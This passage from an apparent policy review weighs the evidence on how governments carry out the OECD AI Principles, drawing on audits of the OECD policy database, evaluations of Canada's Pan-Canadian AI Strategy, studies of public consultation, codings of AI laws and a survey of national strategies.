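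In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, a shorter and simpler form meant especially to attract small and medium-sized companies. The deadline for inclusion in its next review is 1 September 2026. The OECD also invites companies to update their reports every year. If enough do, readers can see whether a company's account of its practices changes over time, which they could not do with the first 25 reports alone.

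## What outside researchers found in the policies

The database entries, the questionnaire answers and the companies' reports all come from the organisations they describe. Outside researchers have checked some of this material or studied the policies directly. The two studies closest to the subject use data from August and October 2022. By May 2023, the cut-off for the OECD's own report, governments may have changed or corrected some of what these researchers saw.

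### Four evaluations among 814 entries

Susan Aaronson of George Washington University checked the database most closely. Her *Building Trust in AI* (2023) was published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. She and an assistant read the entries for 61 countries and the EU as they stood on 25 August 2022, then compared them with what national governments had published.

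The site listed 814 initiatives, but 30 entries were blank and four were duplicates, so the total was about 4% too high. Aaronson classified 174 of the rest as strategies or other plans, 134 as grants or funded programmes, 82 as new public bodies, and 56 as laws or regulations. These counts support the 2023 report's general picture that governments mostly planned, spent money and set up new bodies, and made relatively few binding rules.

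Her findings on evaluation are less comfortable. Governments had marked 48 initiatives as evaluated, and she followed up each one.

| What the entry led to | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| No link at all | 27 |
| A report that was not an evaluation | 8 |
| An evaluation with a clear method | 4 |
| An evaluation in progress, with no method given | 3 |
| An error page | 3 |
| A government website without the evaluation | 2 |
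| A Japanese document she could not translate | 1 |

The four real evaluations make up 0.49% of the 814 initiatives, and only one of them, of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, concerns a policy designed for AI. Canada's other evaluation, from 2015, concerns genomics research. Norway's, from 2011, concerns its data protection authority, and Denmark's concerns a general innovation fund.

In comments on an early version of the study, the OECD said that most national AI initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and might be too new to evaluate. It added that it encourages countries to evaluate their policies. Aaronson answered that some programmes were decades old, citing an Italian one from 1969 and a Belgian one from 1984, and asked why governments had not made evaluation a priority.

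The OECD's defence that initiatives were too new to evaluate holds for most entries, since a research programme that began in 2020 may have little to show by 2022. The old programmes are also weak counterexamples. The Italian one is a supercomputing centre, and Aaronson acknowledges in a footnote that the centre is probably younger than the consortium behind it. But the initiatives' age doesn't explain why governments marked 48 of them as evaluated and linked to only four evaluations with a clear method. Evaluations may exist for some of the 27 initiatives without a link, but nobody could check them through the database. The OECD still called evaluation rare in 2024, when its defence was weaker because the initiatives were older.

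Aaronson found that the database could both overstate and understate what governments were doing. She found no sign of some actions that governments had listed, such as public consultations, although she doesn't say how many. Many members of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, did not list their membership, although Canada did. OECD staff told her that contact points may lack complete information from all the agencies working on AI, so a missing entry is poor evidence that a country has no policy.

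Her count of titles is a weaker measure. She found only 41 initiatives with "trust", "responsible", "ethical" or "inclusive" in the title and took this as a sign that few dealt directly with trustworthy AI. The OECD listed 170 under its five values. As she acknowledges, her count misses Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a binding rule that does more for trustworthy AI than most documents with "ethical" in the title.

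### The evaluation of Canada's AI strategy

The Canadian link on AI led to Accenture and CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* (2020). CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, had led the strategy since 2017 with C$125 million of federal money. It and Accenture, a consultancy, assessed the strategy's results in talent, research, education, commercialisation, social effects and responsible AI. They used more than 50 indicators from public sources and CIFAR's internal data, and concluded that Canada's AI centres had become "a coordinated and flourishing ecosystem".

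Aaronson calls the assessment's independence "not clear" in a table, because CIFAR worked so closely with Accenture, but lists independence as a strength in an appendix, because the evaluators were outside the Canadian government. Both judgements are defensible, since the evaluators were independent of ministers but not of CIFAR, whose programme they were judging. CIFAR shares the copyright, and the acknowledgements thank staff at the three research institutes that the strategy supports. CIFAR also had a lot to gain from a good result. The assessment urges Canada to keep supporting the strategy, and the second phase brought CIFAR another C$208 million.

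More seriously, Accenture and CIFAR credit the strategy with things that might have happened anyway. Their "key impacts" include the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, which Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared for work done long before the strategy began in 2017. They also include a 50% rise in foreign investment, but that figure covers all information and communication technology.

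Their chart of Canadian AI firms supports their case even less. It shows 179 firms in 2014, 364 in 2016, 498 in 2017 and 626 in 2019. The number doubled in the two years to 2016, before the strategy existed, and grew by only about a quarter in the two years after 2017. This isn't evidence that the strategy succeeded, though it doesn't prove failure either, since a programme for researchers may take years to produce companies. A fully independent evaluator using the same indicators would have had the same difficulty, and the methodology section does describe the work as an "initial discovery exercise".

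Aaronson counted only evaluations that governments linked in the database, and at least one other was under way. By April 2022, the audit branch of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge of the strategy, had a draft summary of its evaluation of CIFAR's funding (ISED, 2022). The evaluation included the strategy's first phase.

The same branch later produced the best available evidence on whether a government carried out its AI strategy. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) covers the second phase up to March 2025, using interviews, surveys, case studies and programme data. The evaluators work for the department that leads the strategy, so they are not fully independent either. But they compared results with numerical targets and reported failures:

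- **Research chairs.** The strategy funded 129 in 2023–24, close to the target of 135 by March 2026.
- **Graduates supervised by those chairs.** There were 310 in 2023–24, against a target of 160.
- **International standing.** Canada was meant to rank second on a Stanford index of national AI strength but fell to third.
- **Computing power.** A C$40 million project to give AI researchers more of it ran one to two years late on most of its main activities.

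At least one target was easy to meet. The institutes were supposed to run two projects a year on AI's effects on society and ran between 14 and 25. Still, this evaluation has information that the policy database can't provide. Throughout the delay, an entry for the computing project would have looked much the same, and the OECD would have counted it under Principle 2.2.

Canada's rules on public finances required ISED to evaluate the strategy. A legal duty like this is probably a better way to get policies evaluated than a question in an OECD survey. However, the evaluators left out the strategy's work on AI standards because a state-owned corporation runs it, so they examined research, skills and commercial use closely but not the work most relevant to the five values.

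### Whom governments consulted

Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, examined whether governments had consulted the public on their national AI strategies. They used a university dataset on 68 countries and the EU, with information up to October 2022. Of these, 43 had a strategy, 18 had tried to engage citizens in developing it, and 13 had issued an open invitation to comment. They found evidence that comments had shaped the final text in only four: Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay.

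Germany may not belong among the four. Aaronson and Zable describe them as a subset of the 13 with an open call, but by their own account Germany consulted only organisations. The German government also never explained how it had used the comments. Aaronson and Zable infer that the comments had an effect because the strategy discusses them at length. Without Germany, three of the 43 (7%) have clear evidence of such an effect.

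Chile went furthest in consulting the public on its AI strategy. It held regional round tables, published a report on the results and added new objectives in response, including one on regulating personal data. In Uruguay, an official replied to each comment, though there were only 28. Other countries also received few responses, with 46 in the United States, 51 in Norway and 413 in the United Kingdom. India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after they had finished their strategies.

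Consulting the public on a strategy is not one of the ten Principles, so these results are little evidence about compliance. But they qualify the OECD's account of how governments make AI policy. In 2021 the OECD wrote that governments often involve stakeholders, and named Canada and Chile as countries that engage citizens. Aaronson and Zable confirm this for Chile, but they found that 25 of the 43 governments with a strategy had not consulted the public, and Canada is not among the 18 that had. They may have missed some consultations, because they counted only those on a single official strategy document and relied mainly on what they could find online.

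Canada's 2025 consultation drew at least 11,000 people, nearly seven times the 1,639 France had counted in its own. According to Baker McKenzie, the main themes in the government's summary included risk-based regulation and national AI literacy. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa describes how ISED used language models to sort the answers into themes, with human checks to ensure that at least 90% went into the right category. This makes a large consultation manageable, but it could also put up to 1,100 answers in the wrong category if each person gave one answer. Canada would still have to show which answers changed its strategy, which most governments failed to do in 2022.

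### Which values became legal requirements

The OECD's counts of initiatives by Principle don't show how much of a law deals with each one. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) examines the contents of the laws instead. Fritz and Giardini work on the Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation worldwide.

The researchers read 11 AI rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States, paragraph by paragraph. They labelled every provision using a list of more than 70 types of requirement, then matched each type to one of the OECD's five values. This gave them the share of each jurisdiction's requirements that serves each value, as judged by the researchers rather than the government concerned.

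| Value | Share of requirements |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Over 40% in the EU's AI Act and over 30% in the United States |
| Fairness | Over 30% in China, the highest of any jurisdiction |
| Safety | About 20% across jurisdictions |
| Transparency | Over 25% outside the three big economic powers |
| Inclusive growth | The lowest overall, and slightly over 10% in the United States, where it features most |

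Principle 1.1, which covers inclusive growth and well-being, had over 300 initiatives in the OECD's policy database by January 2024, but lawmakers wrote few requirements for it. Governments seem to pursue well-being mainly by funding projects, as Germany does with environmental AI, and accountability mainly by making rules. The number of initiatives under a Principle is therefore a poor guide to how much the law requires.

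Fritz and Giardini also found that governments use different requirements to pursue the same value. To promote transparency, some governments give people a right to information, others make companies disclose information publicly, and others require watermarks on AI-generated content. The OECD counts all of these alike, although a watermark doesn't help explain a decision.

The researchers' percentages measure shares rather than amounts, so a short law with two clauses on safety could score higher than a long one with twenty. Some of the text, such as the Brazilian and Canadian bills, was not binding. The percentages also depend on which version of the Principles the researchers used. They updated the study in June 2024, after the OECD had moved risk management and traceability from safety to accountability, which may explain some of accountability's lead. A match with the Principles is also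 not a sign of their influence, since China, a non-Adherent, has the largest share on fairness.

### What strategies promise

The largest recent study of national AI strategies is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They found 95 countries with a strategy and coded 74 documents, counting updated versions separately and leaving out documents not available in English. They recorded which goals, methods and principles appeared in each.

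Faveri and Bhasin confirm the OECD's finding that research is a top priority, since 71 of the 74 strategies support it. The OECD reported in 2024 that most strategies address human-centred values, and Faveri and Bhasin found ethical use of AI in 68. But only 23 had human rights as a goal, and fewer than 35 mentioned respect for human dignity or ensuring diversity and inclusion. Fewer than 30 planned to encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation. Many governments evidently endorse ethical AI without saying which rights they mean to protect or what rules they will make.

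Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, similarly report that ethical goals in the OECD's own collection of strategies often lack matching regulation. They give their sample size only as "15-20" strategies, so their study adds little support.

Faveri and Bhasin suggest that some governments may be "ethics washing", or using ethical language without acting on it. Their data can't settle this, because a country might mention human rights in its AI strategy and do nothing more, or leave them out because its constitution or data protection law already protects them. Testing the claim would require checking each promise against budgets, laws and results, as ISED's evaluators did for parts of one country's strategy.
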